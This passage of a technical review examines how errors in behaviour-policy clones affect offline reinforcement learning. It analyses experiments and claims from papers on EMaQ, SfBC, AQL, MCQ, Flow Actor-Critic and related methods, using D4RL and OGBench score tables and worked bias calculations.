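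More data helped the neural clone, whose own return rose from 1.47 to 1.88, but hardly helped the pseudo-count clone. Its error probably comes from the model class, which averages over nearby states and so blurs the policy however many transitions there are.

A cloned policy's own return is a poor guide to how well an offline RL algorithm performs with it. With 10,000 transitions, the pseudo-count clone's return was 0.62 lower than the neural clone's, but Soft-SPIBB's average return was 0.15 higher with the pseudo-count clone, although its worst 1% of runs were worse. Soft-SPIBB does not take a maximum over clone samples, so these results do not measure how much damage a rare unsupported sample does in a backup that takes one.

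### Matching the probabilities or staying in the support

In Kumar and colleagues' grid world, the backup that only evaluated the behaviour policy used the policy's true probabilities, so it had no cloning error. It still did worse than the backup that restricted actions to the policy's support but left their probabilities free. An accurate clone is therefore not enough if the algorithm uses it to copy the probabilities. The experiment stored values in a table, which keeps each state's error separate, whereas a neural critic would spread errors between similar states and actions. The results therefore support the ranking of the backups but not the size of the gaps between them.

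*ReDS*, a later paper on support constraints, illustrates the problem with driving. Nearly everyone stops at a red light, but when merging onto a highway, some drivers merge well and many hesitate or merge dangerously. If a constraint has the same strength everywhere, making it tight enough to keep the policy stopping at red lights also makes the policy copy the bad merging, while making it loose enough to improve the merging may let the policy run the light. A support constraint lets the policy choose the good mergers' actions and still rules out running the light.

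BEAR relies on the maximum mean discrepancy to constrain the support more than the probabilities. Kumar and colleagues checked this on a known one-dimensional Gaussian. With up to about ten samples, the estimated distance between the Gaussian and a uniform distribution over its main region could be slightly lower than the estimated distance between the Gaussian and itself.

This result could also come from bias in the estimate, which is too high on average. The excess grows with the spread of each distribution and shrinks with the number of samples, so a narrower distribution can get a lower score just because it is narrow. With one sample from each distribution, the squared estimate is 2 − 2k(x, y), where k is the kernel, a measure of similarity that falls with distance. The estimate then depends only on the distance between the two samples, and can mislead in the same way as the squared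 distance.

How much of this remains with four samples depends on the kernel. For the policy that chooses −0.5 or 0.5, with the kernel width of 20 that Kumar and colleagues used, an actor that always outputs 0 gets about half the average squared estimate of an exact copy under a Gaussian kernel. Under a Laplacian kernel, it gets 2.5 times as much, so the exact copy scores better. Kumar and colleagues found that both kernels worked well in their robot experiments, so the weakness in this example may matter less in practice.

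### A car with two good directions

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling*, designed a task in which the average action is the worst one. A car starts between two endpoints and earns the same reward for reaching either in time. The action is a throttle between −1 and 1. Its sign sets the car's direction and its size sets the acceleration, so the best action in every state is −1 or 1. About half of the trajectories in the dataset end at each endpoint. A second dataset omits the trajectories that end on the left.

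The paper's own method, SfBC, draws candidate actions from a diffusion model trained to imitate the behaviour policy and uses a critic to choose among them. It scored 100 on both datasets. Of the seven other methods, six scored 100 on the one-sided data and one scored 96.3, but all seven scored between 0 and 88 on the two-sided data. Because the environment and the methods stayed the same, the second direction in the data must have caused the drop.

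This can happen even with an accurate critic. Several of these methods fit a Gaussian policy to the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher estimated values. If −1 and 1 are equally good, they get equal weight, so the best-fitting mean is 0 and the car stays where it is. A plot of the chosen actions over the car's states showed the same pattern, with SfBC near full throttle almost everywhere and the single-peaked policies favouring neither direction.

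The task clearly shows the direction of the effect but probably exaggerates its size, because few real tasks have two equally good actions with a useless one exactly between them. Chen and colleagues say that existing benchmarks lack tasks with several optimal solutions. Most of the failures also occurred in the policy that acts, not in a clone that supplies actions to a Bellman backup. The closest comparison for a clone is BCQ, which chooses among samples from a CVAE and scored 88 on the two-sided data. But BCQ shifts its samples with a perturbation network and trains its critic differently from SfBC, so we can't attribute the 12-point gap to the diffusion model alone.

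## Experiments that replace the behaviour model and keep the rest

Researchers can't measure the cloning error on a real dataset, but they can train the same algorithm with two different clones and compare the returns. These experiments come closest to isolating the effect of the clone, though two problems affect nearly all of them. Many algorithms use the clone both in the Bellman target and to propose actions when the agent acts, so a higher score may come from better Q-values or only from better candidate actions. A new generative model also usually comes with a different network size, training schedule or sampler.

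### Two clones with the same return

Ghasemipour and colleagues ran one of the cleaner comparisons of behaviour models. Their algorithm, EMaQ, uses the max-over-N backup, so every action in its targets comes from the behaviour model. They fitted an autoregressive model and a CVAE, with roughly the same number of parameters, to 12 D4RL datasets: HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, each with data from a random policy, a half-trained policy, that policy's training history, and a mixture of half-trained and fully trained policies. They froze each behaviour model before Q-learning began, then ran EMaQ with N between 5 and 400. They trained the autoregressive model with only two random seeds per dataset, and they show the comparison in plots without a table of scores.

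The two clones earned almost the same return when they controlled the robot directly, but EMaQ's Q-learning scored much lower using the CVAE than using the autoregressive clone. EMaQ matched and often beat BEAR's published scores with the autoregressive clone, but mostly fell below them with the CVAE. Its scores rose steadily with N on several datasets with the autoregressive clone and on none with the CVAE.

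A clone's return mostly reflects what it does on a typical step. If 1% of a clone's actions lie outside the support, the robot takes about ten such actions in a thousand-step episode and may well recover from them all. A backup that draws 400 actions from the same clone will include at least one of them in 98% of its targets, and will use it whenever the critic overrates it. A clone can also leave out good but uncommon actions. Its return won't show this either, because the behaviour policy rarely took those actions.

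Ghasemipour and colleagues suspect that the CVAE strayed outside the data, but their sampler makes it at least as plausible that its actions were too narrowly distributed. They used the CVAE from an existing codebase. Its sampler draws a code from a standard normal distribution, clips each component to between −0.5 and 0.5, and uses the decoder's mean output. Only 38% of draws from a standard normal distribution fall in that range. The code has two components per action dimension, so HalfCheetah, with its six joints, needs twelve, and the chance that clipping changes none of them is about one in 100,000. The samples therefore come from a narrower distribution than the one the CVAE learned. A narrower clone can still control the robot well, but it gives the maximum a smaller range of actions to choose from, which would explain both the equal returns and the lack of improvement with N.

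Ghasemipour and colleagues also got different results from BCQ and BEAR when they replaced the behaviour model. But EMaQ depends more heavily on that model, because BCQ can adjust the actions it samples from the model and BEAR takes its target actions from an actor.

Ghasemipour and colleagues don't conclude that autoregressive models are better than CVAEs in general. The details of the clone also mattered among autoregressive models. On harder tasks (mazes, a kitchen and a robotic hand), their most important model change was to divide each action dimension into 80 bins instead of 40. This halved the width of the bin within which the model samples uniformly, from 0.05 to 0.025. They suggest using EMaQ itself to judge how well a clone represents a dataset. That is a more demanding test than the clone's return, but the result also depends on the critic and on N.

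### Diffusion, Gaussian and autoencoder clones

Chen and colleagues swapped the clone in SfBC, the method that draws candidate actions from a diffusion model and lets a critic choose among them. SfBC trains its critic in a few long rounds. In the first round, the critic fits the returns recorded in the dataset. After each round, the algorithm computes new targets by working backwards through every recorded trajectory:

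Rₙ = rₙ + γ · max( Rₙ₊₁, Vₙ₊₁ ),

where V is an average of the Q-values of 16 clone samples, weighted strongly towards the highest. Each target is thus a sum of recorded rewards, usually followed by one estimated value at some later state. Errors can't accumulate at every step, as they do in a one-step backup. However, the maximum searches the rest of the trajectory for the highest estimate, so one overrated state can raise the targets of all the steps before it.

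Clone samples enter the targets once in the locomotion tasks, which use two rounds, and three or four times in the maze tasks, which use four or five. They would enter hundreds of thousands of times in a long run of ordinary backups, so SfBC is a mild test of how cloning errors compound.

Chen and colleagues replaced the diffusion model of the behaviour policy with a Gaussian and with BCQ's CVAE. They used four seeds for the diffusion version and three for each of the others. The table shows each version's average score by type of data.

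| Data | Diffusion | Gaussian | CVAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locomotion, one half-trained policy | 60.3 | 60.8 | 62.7 |
| Locomotion, training history | 62.8 | 56.6 | 54.4 |
| Locomotion, half-trained and expert | 103.7 | 86.2 | 95.5 |
| AntMaze, small | 88.7 | 90.8 | 85.0 |
| AntMaze, medium | 81.7 | 82.5 | 66.7 |
| AntMaze, large | 52.4 | 35.0 | 27.5 |

The diffusion clone brought no benefit on data from a single policy, which a Gaussian probably approximates well. It helped on data from several policies, but unevenly. On the half-trained and expert mixture, the Gaussian scored 38 points lower than the diffusion model on Walker2d and 13 lower on HalfCheetah, but less than one point lower on Hopper. In the mazes, the Gaussian did about as well as the diffusion model except in the largest. It also beat the CVAE on average in all three sizes, so a more flexible model is evidently not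 always a better clone.

The diffusion model supplies the 32 actions that the agent chooses from when it acts, as well as samples for the targets, so a better clone could help through better candidates or better Q-values. Chen and colleagues ran another version that stops after the first round, so its critic learns only from recorded returns and the clone matters only for acting. On the half-trained and expert mixture, this version scored 103.3 and the full method scored 103.7, so using clone samples in the targets added almost nothing there. The Gaussian's lower score could come from poor candidates or from targets that its samples made worse. A version with Gaussian targets and diffusion candidates would separate the two, but Chen and colleagues don't report one.

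The diffusion clone also uses a larger, more complex network, trained for 500 passes over the data, while the other two use small standard networks trained for 300,000 updates.

A change to the sampler avoids this problem, because the trained diffusion model stays the same and only the number of denoising steps varies.

| Denoising steps | Locomotion | AntMaze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
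| 10 | 72.9 | 65.7 |
| 15 | 75.6 | 74.2 |
| 25 | 74.4 | 73.0 |

The method collapsed with five steps, and extra accuracy beyond 15 steps did not improve the score. The collapse is weak evidence about Bellman backups, since an agent whose candidate actions are all bad will fail whatever its critic has learned. The plateau is more informative because it shows that once the samples are good enough, the remaining cloning error no longer limits the score on these tasks.

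### A generator that also maximises Q

Wei and colleagues argued that cloning error inflates the error of the Q-function, so they tried to reduce the cloning error itself. In their method, AQL, a CVAE reconstructs the recorded action, and a residual network takes the state and the reconstruction and outputs a corrected action. The two networks train together on the usual CVAE loss plus the distance between the corrected and recorded actions (squared error for continuous actions, cross-entropy for discrete ones).

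The AQL paper supports its design with a theorem that, for deterministic policies under squared or logarithmic loss, every local optimum of the corrected model fits at least as well as the best linear rescaling of the CVAE's output. The theorem allows the improvement to be zero, and it concerns only the loss on the data the model is fitted to. It also treats the CVAE as fixed, while AQL trains it along with the correction. The proof also has a gap, because the lemma it relies on requires the loss to vary smoothly with the weights, but the proof argues that the network varies smoothly with its input.

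The bigger complication is that AQL also changes the rest of the algorithm. It builds on BEAR but replaces BEAR's separate clone and actor with one generator. The generator is trained to raise the smaller of two critics' values while keeping its cloning loss below 0.05, and a slowly updated copy of it supplies the actions in the Bellman target. Some of the generator's distance from the data is therefore deliberate.

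Wei and colleagues checked that AQL reduces cloning error by plotting the squared distance between generated and recorded actions over the last 500 training batches. AQL's error was consistently lower than BEAR's, and both stayed below 0.05 in most cases. BCQ's error was higher. Squared distance is a poor measure of a clone because it favours one that always outputs the average action. They also attribute the low errors of AQL and BEAR to the 0.05 constraint, which BCQ lacks. If they are right, the plot partly measures how tightly each algorithm ties its policy to the data.

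It is also unclear whether the CVAE was given the recorded action as input when it reproduced it. If actions are uniformly random between −1 and 1, no model given only the state can have a mean squared error below a third. An error under 0.05 on data like that would have to come from reconstructing a known action, which doesn't measure how good fresh samples would be.

Wei and colleagues then compared returns on nine D4RL datasets with three seeds each. They print a figure in brackets beside AQL's score, presumably a standard deviation, and the last column of the table gives it as a share of that score.

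| Dataset | BCQ | BEAR | AQL | AQL against BEAR | Spread of AQL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah, random | −1 | 2,831 | 3,053 | +8% | 33% |
| Hopper, random | 324 | 350 | 379 | +8% | 7% |
| Walker2d, random | 228 | 336 | 350 | +4% | 17% |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,343 | 4,159 | 4,397 | +6% | 7% |
| Hopper, medium | 1,752 | 1,675 | 1,768 | +6% | 25% |
| Walker2d, medium | 2,441 | 2,717 | 1,764 | −35% | 25% |
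| HalfCheetah, expert | 10,539 | 13,130 | 12,303 | −6% | 10% |
| Hopper, expert | 3,411 | 3,567 | 3,976 | +11% | 7% |
| Walker2d, expert | 3,259 | 3,026 | 3,254 | +8% | 7% |

AQL beat BEAR on seven of the nine datasets. If the two were equally good, AQL would win on at least seven by chance about 9% of the time. Only three of the gains are larger than AQL's spread across seeds. The largest difference in the table is AQL's loss on the medium Walker2d dataset.

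AQL gained about as much on the random datasets as on the others. A random policy is easy to clone, since all actions are about equally likely, so a better generative model should hardly matter there. This suggests that the gains come from something other than cloning accuracy, such as the extra network or the merging of clone and actor.

A second experiment combined AQL with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which uses no behaviour clone and lowers the Q-values of the policy's actions relative to those of recorded actions. The combination, AQL-C, beat CQL on all nine datasets, but on six of them the gain was smaller than the spread in CQL's results. The gain was much larger on the expert Walker2d data, where CQL collapsed to 3% of the expert's return and AQL-C reached 70%. AQL alone reached 71% there, so staying near the data was enough to prevent the collapse.

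The result was reversed on the medium Walker2d data, where AQL scored 38% and both CQL and AQL-C scored 76%. Adding the conservative term eliminated AQL's largest deficit against CQL without changing the generative model, so the problem was probably that the critic overestimated the value of some of the generator's actions.

Wei and colleagues also tested AQL in the one-against-one mode of the video game Honor of Kings, where the state consists of 2,823 numbers and the agent chooses among 79 actions. They compared it with DQN, a standard unconstrained algorithm, and with a version of BCQ for discrete actions. After every training iteration, each agent played 60 rounds against the game's built-in scripted opponent. BCQ and AQL learned much faster than DQN, and AQL had the highest win rate.

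However, this experiment was online. The agents kept generating new data by playing against copies of themselves, sometimes choosing random actions, so an agent that overrated an action could try it and discover the error. The result supports using a residual generator to speed up online learning, but it can't show how cloning errors build up when the data are fixed.

More recent methods also merge the clone with the actor. *Compositional Average Velocity Modeling for Efficient Diffusion Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Syarubany and colleagues, 2026) trains a single network that turns noise into an action in one pass. The network's loss adds a cloning term and subtracts a weighted Q-value, and the same network supplies the action in the target. This saves time, but there is no separate clone to swap, so any change to the generative model also changes the actor.

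### Replacing the density

Supported Value Regularization (SVR) needs the clone's density, not its samples, because it uses a ratio to cancel its penalty on recorded actions. This ratio is SVR's own sampling density divided by the clone's. Chae and colleagues attribute SVR's overestimates in their one-state problem to this ratio. They explain that a Gaussian clone puts high density on regions that are almost empty, so the ratio becomes very large.

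The explanation has the direction wrong. The clone's density is in the denominator, so the ratio is too small where the density is too high and becomes very large where the density is too low. The two errors occur together because the probability that a Gaussian places in the gap between two modes is missing from the modes.

In data like theirs, with 80% of the actions around 0.5 and 20% around −0.3, the best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.34 if each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.1 (an assumption for illustration). At 0.1, in the middle of the gap, the Gaussian's density is almost 700 times the true density. It is a third of the true density at the centre of the large cluster and about a quarter at the centre of the small one.

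In SVR, the error in the gap does no damage because there are no recorded actions there to cancel the penalty, so the Q-values go down as intended. The damage happens at the clusters, where the low modelled density makes SVR raise the values of recorded actions, and the network can spread this overestimate to nearby unsupported actions.

Errors of a factor of 3 or 4 multiply across a robot's joints. If six joints each had this distribution independently, the fitted density at the centre of all the small clusters would be about 5,000 times too low. In one dimension, the ratio reaches the thousands only far out in the Gaussian's tail. At −1, the edge of the action range, the fitted density is 0.0004, so a sampling density of 4 there would make the ratio 10,000.

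The one-state experiment shows that an accurate clone of the behaviour policy is not enough to prevent overestimation. Flow Q-Learning used the same kind of flow clone as Flow Actor-Critic but didn't penalize the critic, and its critic still overestimated actions outside the data. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the density estimate, because Flow Actor-Critic differs from SVR in its penalty and actor as well as its clone.

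A poor density estimate doesn't always lower scores much on the standard benchmarks. SPOT (2022) uses a CVAE's lower bound on the density to keep its actor on well-supported actions. In the four-mode test by Chae and colleagues, that kind of bound was far from the true density. Yet on nine D4RL locomotion datasets, they list average scores of 85.9 for SPOT and 88.2 for their own method. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the small gap doesn't show that the density is unimportant, but it makes a large effect on these tasks unlikely.

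Chae and colleagues come closest to a controlled change of density when they vary the number of integration steps in the flow. The network stays the same, but the number of steps affects both the density in the critic's penalty and the actions that anchor the actor. Their method scored well only with 10 or more steps. As with the denoising steps in SfBC, the clone had to reach a certain accuracy, after which more steps mattered little.

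### When a better clone helped

A better behaviour model helped most clearly when the data mixed several policies and the algorithm took its actions directly from the model. Both conditions held for EMaQ on the mixed datasets and for SfBC on the half-trained and expert data. The benefit was small or absent when a single policy had produced the data, or when the algorithm's main weakness was a critic that overestimated action values.

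The results that Chae and colleagues collect for OGBench, a harder benchmark, include two methods that differ mainly in the behaviour clone. IDQL and IFQL both train a critic on recorded actions only, then draw candidate actions from the clone and use the critic to choose among them. IDQL's clone is a diffusion model and IFQL's is a flow model. Since neither critic takes actions from the clone during training, comparing the two methods tests the clone only as a source of candidates when the agent acts.

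| OGBench tasks | IDQL (diffusion) | IFQL (flow) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoid in a medium maze | 0.8 | 60.4 |
| Ant with a ball | 11.8 | 33.2 |
| Moving one cube | 94.6 | 79.2 |
| Manipulating a scene of objects | 46.2 | 30.4 |
| Average of 50 state-based tasks | 22.9 | 30.3 |

The flow model did better on average but worse on some of the manipulation tasks. Both models are flexible, so the 60-point gap between them in the humanoid maze is hard to attribute to cloning accuracy alone. Tuning or implementation may account for much of it.

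In the AntMaze tasks, where the reward can be hundreds of steps away, the critic's training mattered more than the choice of behaviour model. Replacing SfBC's diffusion model with a Gaussian lowered its average maze score from 74.2 to 69.4, and replacing it with a CVAE lowered the score to 59.7. Keeping the diffusion model but training the critic only on recorded returns lowered it to 43.3. EMaQ, which combines a carefully built autoregressive behaviour model with one-step backups, scored 0 in all four medium and large mazes, while SfBC with a Gaussian behaviour model averaged 82.5 in the medium mazes and 35.0 in the large ones. The two papers use different code and settings, but the size of the gap suggests that in long tasks the number of backups between the reward and the start limits the score well before the quality of the behaviour model does.

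## Experiments that limit what a backup takes from the clone

Better generative models raised scores on only some datasets, and no clone is exact. Several methods therefore limit how much the clone's errors can affect the Q-function. They draw fewer samples, filter the candidate actions, use the samples only in an auxiliary loss term, or lower the value of actions to which the clone assigns low density.

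### Fewer samples

Ghasemipour and colleagues ran EMaQ with N at 5, 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 on the 12 locomotion datasets they had used to compare clones. N sets both how many clone samples enter each Bellman target and how many candidates the trained agent chooses from when it acts.

The return rose with N on some datasets, as the tabular theory predicts, and showed no clear pattern on others. On the medium-expert datasets, which mix data from a half-trained and a fully trained policy, small values of N did well and the return tended to fall as N grew. Five samples beat the clone by a wide margin on almost every dataset. With the random HalfCheetah data, drawing five roughly uniform actions and taking the best one raised the return from 0 to about 2,000, which is around 18 on the D4RL scale.

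With ℓ = 0.01, at least one of five draws falls outside the support in only about 5% of targets. The table shows how quickly that protection disappears in the one-state loop. It gives the bias at which the loop settles if the critic always rates unsupported actions 5 above supported ones, with true values of 100 and γ = 0.99.

| Draws N | Bias for ℓ = 0.01 | Bias for ℓ = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
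| 5 | 24 | 2 |
| 25 | 110 | 12 |
| 100 | 314 | 47 |
| 400 | 486 | 163 |

It is tempting to read the medium-expert falls as this growth in action, but the match is poor. The loop's bias is the same for every supported action, so it doesn't change which of them looks best, and the experiment measured returns, not Q-values. Ghasemipour and colleagues also looked at the three medium-expert tasks one by one and found three different problems:

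- On HalfCheetah, a large N slowed training down. The returns were still improving when the runs ended.
- On Hopper, increasing the batch size from 100 to 256 largely removed the fall. The clone was frozen, so it sampled unsupported actions equally often at either batch size. Whatever went wrong must have involved the critic's training.
- On Walker2d, the return climbed to a high value and then dropped very low. That is what a slowly growing overestimate would look like. But BCQ, and BEAR at most of its settings, showed the same hump, so a large N can't be the whole cause.

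Only Walker2d fits the calculation, and it doesn't single out the clone.

N = 400 did so little harm elsewhere probably in part because EMaQ trains eight critics and uses the lowest of their eight values for each action. Suppose all N sampled actions are equally good and each critic's error is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The table shows the median error of the resulting maximum over the actions, in units of σ.

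| Draws N | One critic | Lowest of two | Lowest of eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| 400 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.1 |

Eight independent critics would almost exactly cancel the effect of 400 draws. Real critics give weaker protection because they learn from the same data and targets, and so share many of their errors.

On harder tasks the best N varied a lot. It was 8 on two of the kitchen datasets and 64 on the third, 50 and 100 in the two small mazes, and 128 on the cloned pen dataset for the robotic hand. Several of these values lie at the edge of the range that Ghasemipour and colleagues searched (they tried nothing below 50 in the mazes), so the optimum may be outside that range.

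Another experiment replaced the maximum with an average that gives more weight to higher Q-values. On HalfCheetah, this average matched the plain maximum only with a large weighting parameter, and it barely helped on the medium-expert data.

### Bounded shifts and cautious critics

BCQ uses a perturbation network to shift each action sampled from its clone, within a limit Φ. The network is trained to raise the critic's value, so it can move any sample toward nearby actions that the critic overrates. A max-over-N backup without this network uses such an action only if the clone samples it.

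Ghasemipour and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same frozen autoregressive clones, trying Φ from 0.005 to 0.5 in the locomotion tasks. In the small mazes, BCQ's return rose almost to EMaQ's level and then dropped sharply as training continued. EMaQ stayed stable for twice as many updates, even with N between 50 and 200. At their best settings, EMaQ scored 91 and 94 in the two small mazes and BCQ scored 26 and 68. The perturbation helped on the cloned pen dataset, where BCQ scored 44 and EMaQ 28. This was also one of the tasks where EMaQ did best with the largest N tried, so the clone's unperturbed samples may rarely have included a good enough action.

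BCQ's other safeguard, the weighted minimum over two critics with weight λ on the smaller value, is easier to interpret when rewritten as

mean of the two values − (λ − ½) · (gap between them).

With λ = 0.75, the backup subtracts a quarter of the gap between the two critics from their mean. EMaQ uses λ = 1, which subtracts half the gap and leaves the smaller value. In both cases the penalty is zero where the critics agree, even if they share the same overestimate.

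### Filters

When there are only a few possible actions, the algorithm can check each one instead of sampling. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, adapted BCQ to Atari games in this way. Their clone is a classifier over the buttons, and the backup takes the highest Q-value among the actions that satisfy

β̂(a|s) / max over a′ of β̂(a′|s) > τ.

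When its threshold τ is 0, discrete BCQ is ordinary Q-learning. As τ approaches 1, it becomes imitation of the most common action. On data from one partly trained agent, discrete BCQ beat the other offline algorithms it was compared with.

Because the threshold is relative, it is lower where the data are spread over many actions. With τ = 0.3, the cut-off is 0.27 if the most common action has probability 0.9, but below 0.02 if 18 actions are about equally likely. A small cloning error could then push an unsupported action above the cut-off.

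A max-over-N backup uses an unsupported action only when the clone draws it, but an action that wrongly passes the filter is available in every backup of that state. In the one-state loop, p is then 1, so an overvaluation of about 1% is enough for divergence. The filter can also exclude good actions permanently. If the best action has probability 0.10 and the most common one 0.60, the ratio is 0.17, which is below the threshold, and the best action never enters the target. Fifty draws from the same clone would include it 99.5% of the time.

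Shimizu, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning*, use a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) to identify continuous actions that are far from the data. The CVAE encodes and reconstructs each action the actor proposes, and the critic's loss lowers that action's Q-value if the distance between the action and its reconstruction is at least δ. Their idea is that neural networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly, so only actions far from the data need a penalty.

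The choice of δ fits that aim poorly because δ is the average reconstruction error over the dataset, so recorded actions with above-average errors also count as out of distribution. If the errors were exponentially distributed, that would be 37% of the data. An autoencoder that takes the action as input may also reconstruct some unsupported actions accurately, in which case they would count as in distribution.

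### Substitute targets

Mildly Conservative Q-Learning (MCQ) keeps the clone out of the main target and uses it only to set substitute targets for the actor's actions, at both s and s′. Each of two critics finds its highest Q-value among N clone samples, and the smaller of these maxima is the substitute target y′. With y for the ordinary target, training reduces

λ · (Q(s, a) − y)² + (1 − λ) · (Q of the actor's action − y′)².

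At λ = 1 the clone has no influence, and the algorithm is Soft Actor-Critic, a standard online method.

Lyu and colleagues varied λ and N on two datasets, HalfCheetah medium and Hopper medium-replay (the training history of a half-trained policy). Returns dropped significantly for small λ, and the Q-values collapsed at λ = 0.5 and 0.3. Changing N over a wide range made little difference, and they fixed it at 10.

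A short calculation accounts for both results. Suppose the critic is a table, and consider an action that the dataset contains and the actor also chooses. The loss is smallest at a weighted average of y and y′, in which the substitute target's weight relative to the ordinary target's is

h = (1 − λ) · π(a|s) / ( λ · β(a|s) ).

If y′ differs from the current estimate by a fixed amount e in the one-state loop, the deviation from 100 grows until it reaches 100 · h · e, because with γ at 0.99 the ordinary target corrects only a hundredth of any deviation in each round. The next table assumes that the actor chooses the action as often as the behaviour policy did, so h = (1 − λ)/λ.

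| λ | Estimate if y′ is 0.5 too low | Estimate if y′ is 0.48 too high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 97 | 103 |
| 0.9 | 94 | 105 |
| 0.7 | 79 | 121 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 148 |
| 0.3 | −17 | 212 |

In the earlier example, ten draws gave an excess of 0.48. A max-over-ten backup turns that excess into a bias of 47, but MCQ at λ = 0.95 turns it into only 2.5. MCQ's results are so much milder than its bound on overestimation mostly because the bound concerns only y′, which has little weight in the loss at the usual settings.

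The observed collapse was downwards, so on those two datasets y′ must have been too low rather than too high. This is probably because y′ is the smaller of two maxima, and ten draws from the clone can easily miss the good actions that the actor has found. Unsupported samples from the clone were evidently not the main source of error.

The test of N is less reassuring than it looks, because Lyu and colleagues ran it at λ = 0.95. In the loop, an error in the sampled maximum changes Q by about five times the size of the error at that setting, but by 233 times at λ = 0.3. They tuned λ separately for each dataset, and for 5 of the 15 chose a value below their recommended range of 0.7 to 1, including all three expert datasets (0.5, 0.5 and 0.3). They did not test N at these lower values. Small values of λ may work on expert data because the recorded actions are all about equally good, which would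 keep y′ close to y. Lyu and colleagues instead argue that with such narrow data, the actor's samples are more likely to be out of distribution and need more correction.

On the 15 locomotion datasets, MCQ averaged 79.2. The next best method in the main comparison was IQL, which trains its critic only on recorded actions and averaged 68.9. An appendix includes a stronger competitor, PBRL, which trains an ensemble of critics and penalises their disagreement. PBRL averaged 74.4, which reduces MCQ's lead from about 10 points to about 5. BCQ averaged 64.5. MCQ's advantage came from the poorer data, such as the random Hopper data, where it scored 31.8 against 7.9 for IQL. It had almost no advantage on expert data.

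Two extra safeguards complicate the result. On some datasets Lyu and colleagues subtracted a small constant from y′, and on some they excluded very high value estimates from the updates. They based their claim that no overestimation occurred on plots of stable Q-values, without comparing those values with the returns that the policies earned.

### Density penalties

Flow Actor-Critic (FAC) makes heavier use of the clone. Chae and colleagues store the clone's density for every recorded action, and at each critic update they add α · w · Q to the loss, where the weight w rises from 0 to 1 as the density of the actor's action falls from the threshold κ to zero. In a table, this lowers the target for a supported action by

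(α/2) · w · π(a|s)/β(a|s),

and it pushes the value of an unsupported action towards minus infinity, provided that w is not zero.

That condition fails if the clone gives an unsupported action a density of κ or more. Chae and colleagues call this highly unlikely, and their proof that the actor stays inside the support assumes that the clone's support lies within the true one. A flow can't satisfy that assumption if the behaviour policy's support is bounded, because it smoothly transforms normally distributed noise, which covers the whole space, and so gives every action some density. In practice the method relies on κ being higher than the density the flow gives to unsupported actions.

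They set κ in two ways.

The dataset-wide threshold, the lowest density that the clone gives to any recorded action, is very permissive. If actions followed a single normal distribution, the least likely of a million would be about 4.9 standard deviations from the mean, where the density is more than 100,000 times lower than at the peak. The minimum is also taken over all states, so one state with widely scattered actions sets the threshold for the rest.

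The batch-adaptive threshold is the density of the recorded action in the same state. This is strict, because even an actor that copied the clone perfectly would be penalised half the time. Its action and the recorded one would be draws from the same distribution, so either is equally likely to have the higher density. For a two-dimensional normal distribution, the average w would be 0.25.

Backups also carry a penalty of this kind to earlier states, as they do the false reward in the loop, but with the opposite sign. Chae and colleagues state that Q-values are unbiased wherever the density is above κ, but their proof leaves out the penalties on later actions. If the actor matches the behaviour policy, an average w of 0.25 lowers every value by about 12.5 · α at γ = 0.99. FAC's settings for α range from 0.05 to 10.

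Chae and colleagues' experiments support choosing the threshold carefully. The dataset-wide threshold, the batch-adaptive threshold and a variant that uses the lowest density in each batch scored differently on HalfCheetah medium-expert and in a large maze, but almost the same in a medium maze. They use the batch-adaptive threshold for all locomotion tasks and the dataset-wide one for all D4RL mazes. They also tried replacing the straight line for w with curves. A curve that penalises low densities more heavily did about as well as the line, but one that penalises them less did worse.

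Chae and colleagues also tested for overestimation by comparing FAC with Flow Q-Learning (FQL), which has no critic penalty. For both methods, they drew 1, 10, 30 or 50 actions from the trained actor at each step and executed the one with the highest Q-value. FQL's performance fell significantly as the number of candidates grew, while FAC's stayed level. This is a good test of the critic because the extra draws happen only when the agent acts and can't alter the Q-function. FQL's critic must have overrated some of the actor's samples.

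The two methods differ mainly in the penalty, so comparing their benchmark scores nearly isolates its effect. The table also shows MCQ's scores, which Chae and colleagues took from other papers.

| Average score | MCQ | FQL | FAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OGBench, 50 state-based tasks | – | 43.6 | 60.3 |
| OGBench, 5 image-based tasks | – | 65.4 | 76.0 |
| D4RL locomotion, 9 datasets | 88.5 | 71.8 | 88.2 |
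| D4RL AntMaze, 6 datasets | 46.4 | 83.5 | 90.5 |
| D4RL robotic hand, 8 datasets | 15.4 | 17.6 | 25.9 |

FAC beat FQL in all ten state-based categories of OGBench. In one of them, a 3×3 light-switching puzzle, FAC scored a perfect 100 and FQL scored 29.6, which accounts for over 40% of the difference in their averages. Without that category, the gap is about 11 points instead of 17. Some of the gap may come from tuning, as FAC has an extra coefficient. But Chae and colleagues chose the coefficients on one task in each category and reused them on the other four, so the perfect scores on the other four puzzle tasks did not come from tuning on those tasks.

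With a CVAE and ten samples, MCQ does as well as FAC on D4RL locomotion, which is more evidence that an accurate density isn't necessary there. MCQ falls far behind in the mazes, scoring 2.5 and 7.5 in the two large ones, where FAC scores 90 and 88. One plausible reason is that a small error in the substitute target builds up over more backups when the reward is hundreds of steps away. But the methods also have different actors, and nobody seems to have separated the causes.

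### Less uncertain actions

The methods described so far use the clone to judge actions. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) uses disagreement between two critics instead. It applies this test to an actor's actions, but the test would work equally well on samples from a clone.

1. Let the actor choose an action at the next state s′.
2. Compute a lower bound on its value, which is the mean of the two critics' values minus a multiple of half the gap between them.
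3. Find the direction in which a change to the action would increase this lower bound fastest.
4. Move the action a distance of √(2σ) in that direction, and use the Q-value of the new action in the target.

The multiple is set to 1, so the lower bound is exactly the smaller of the two critics' values, which many algorithms already use in their targets. The new part is the move, which resembles BCQ's perturbation but uses a gradient step in place of a trained network.

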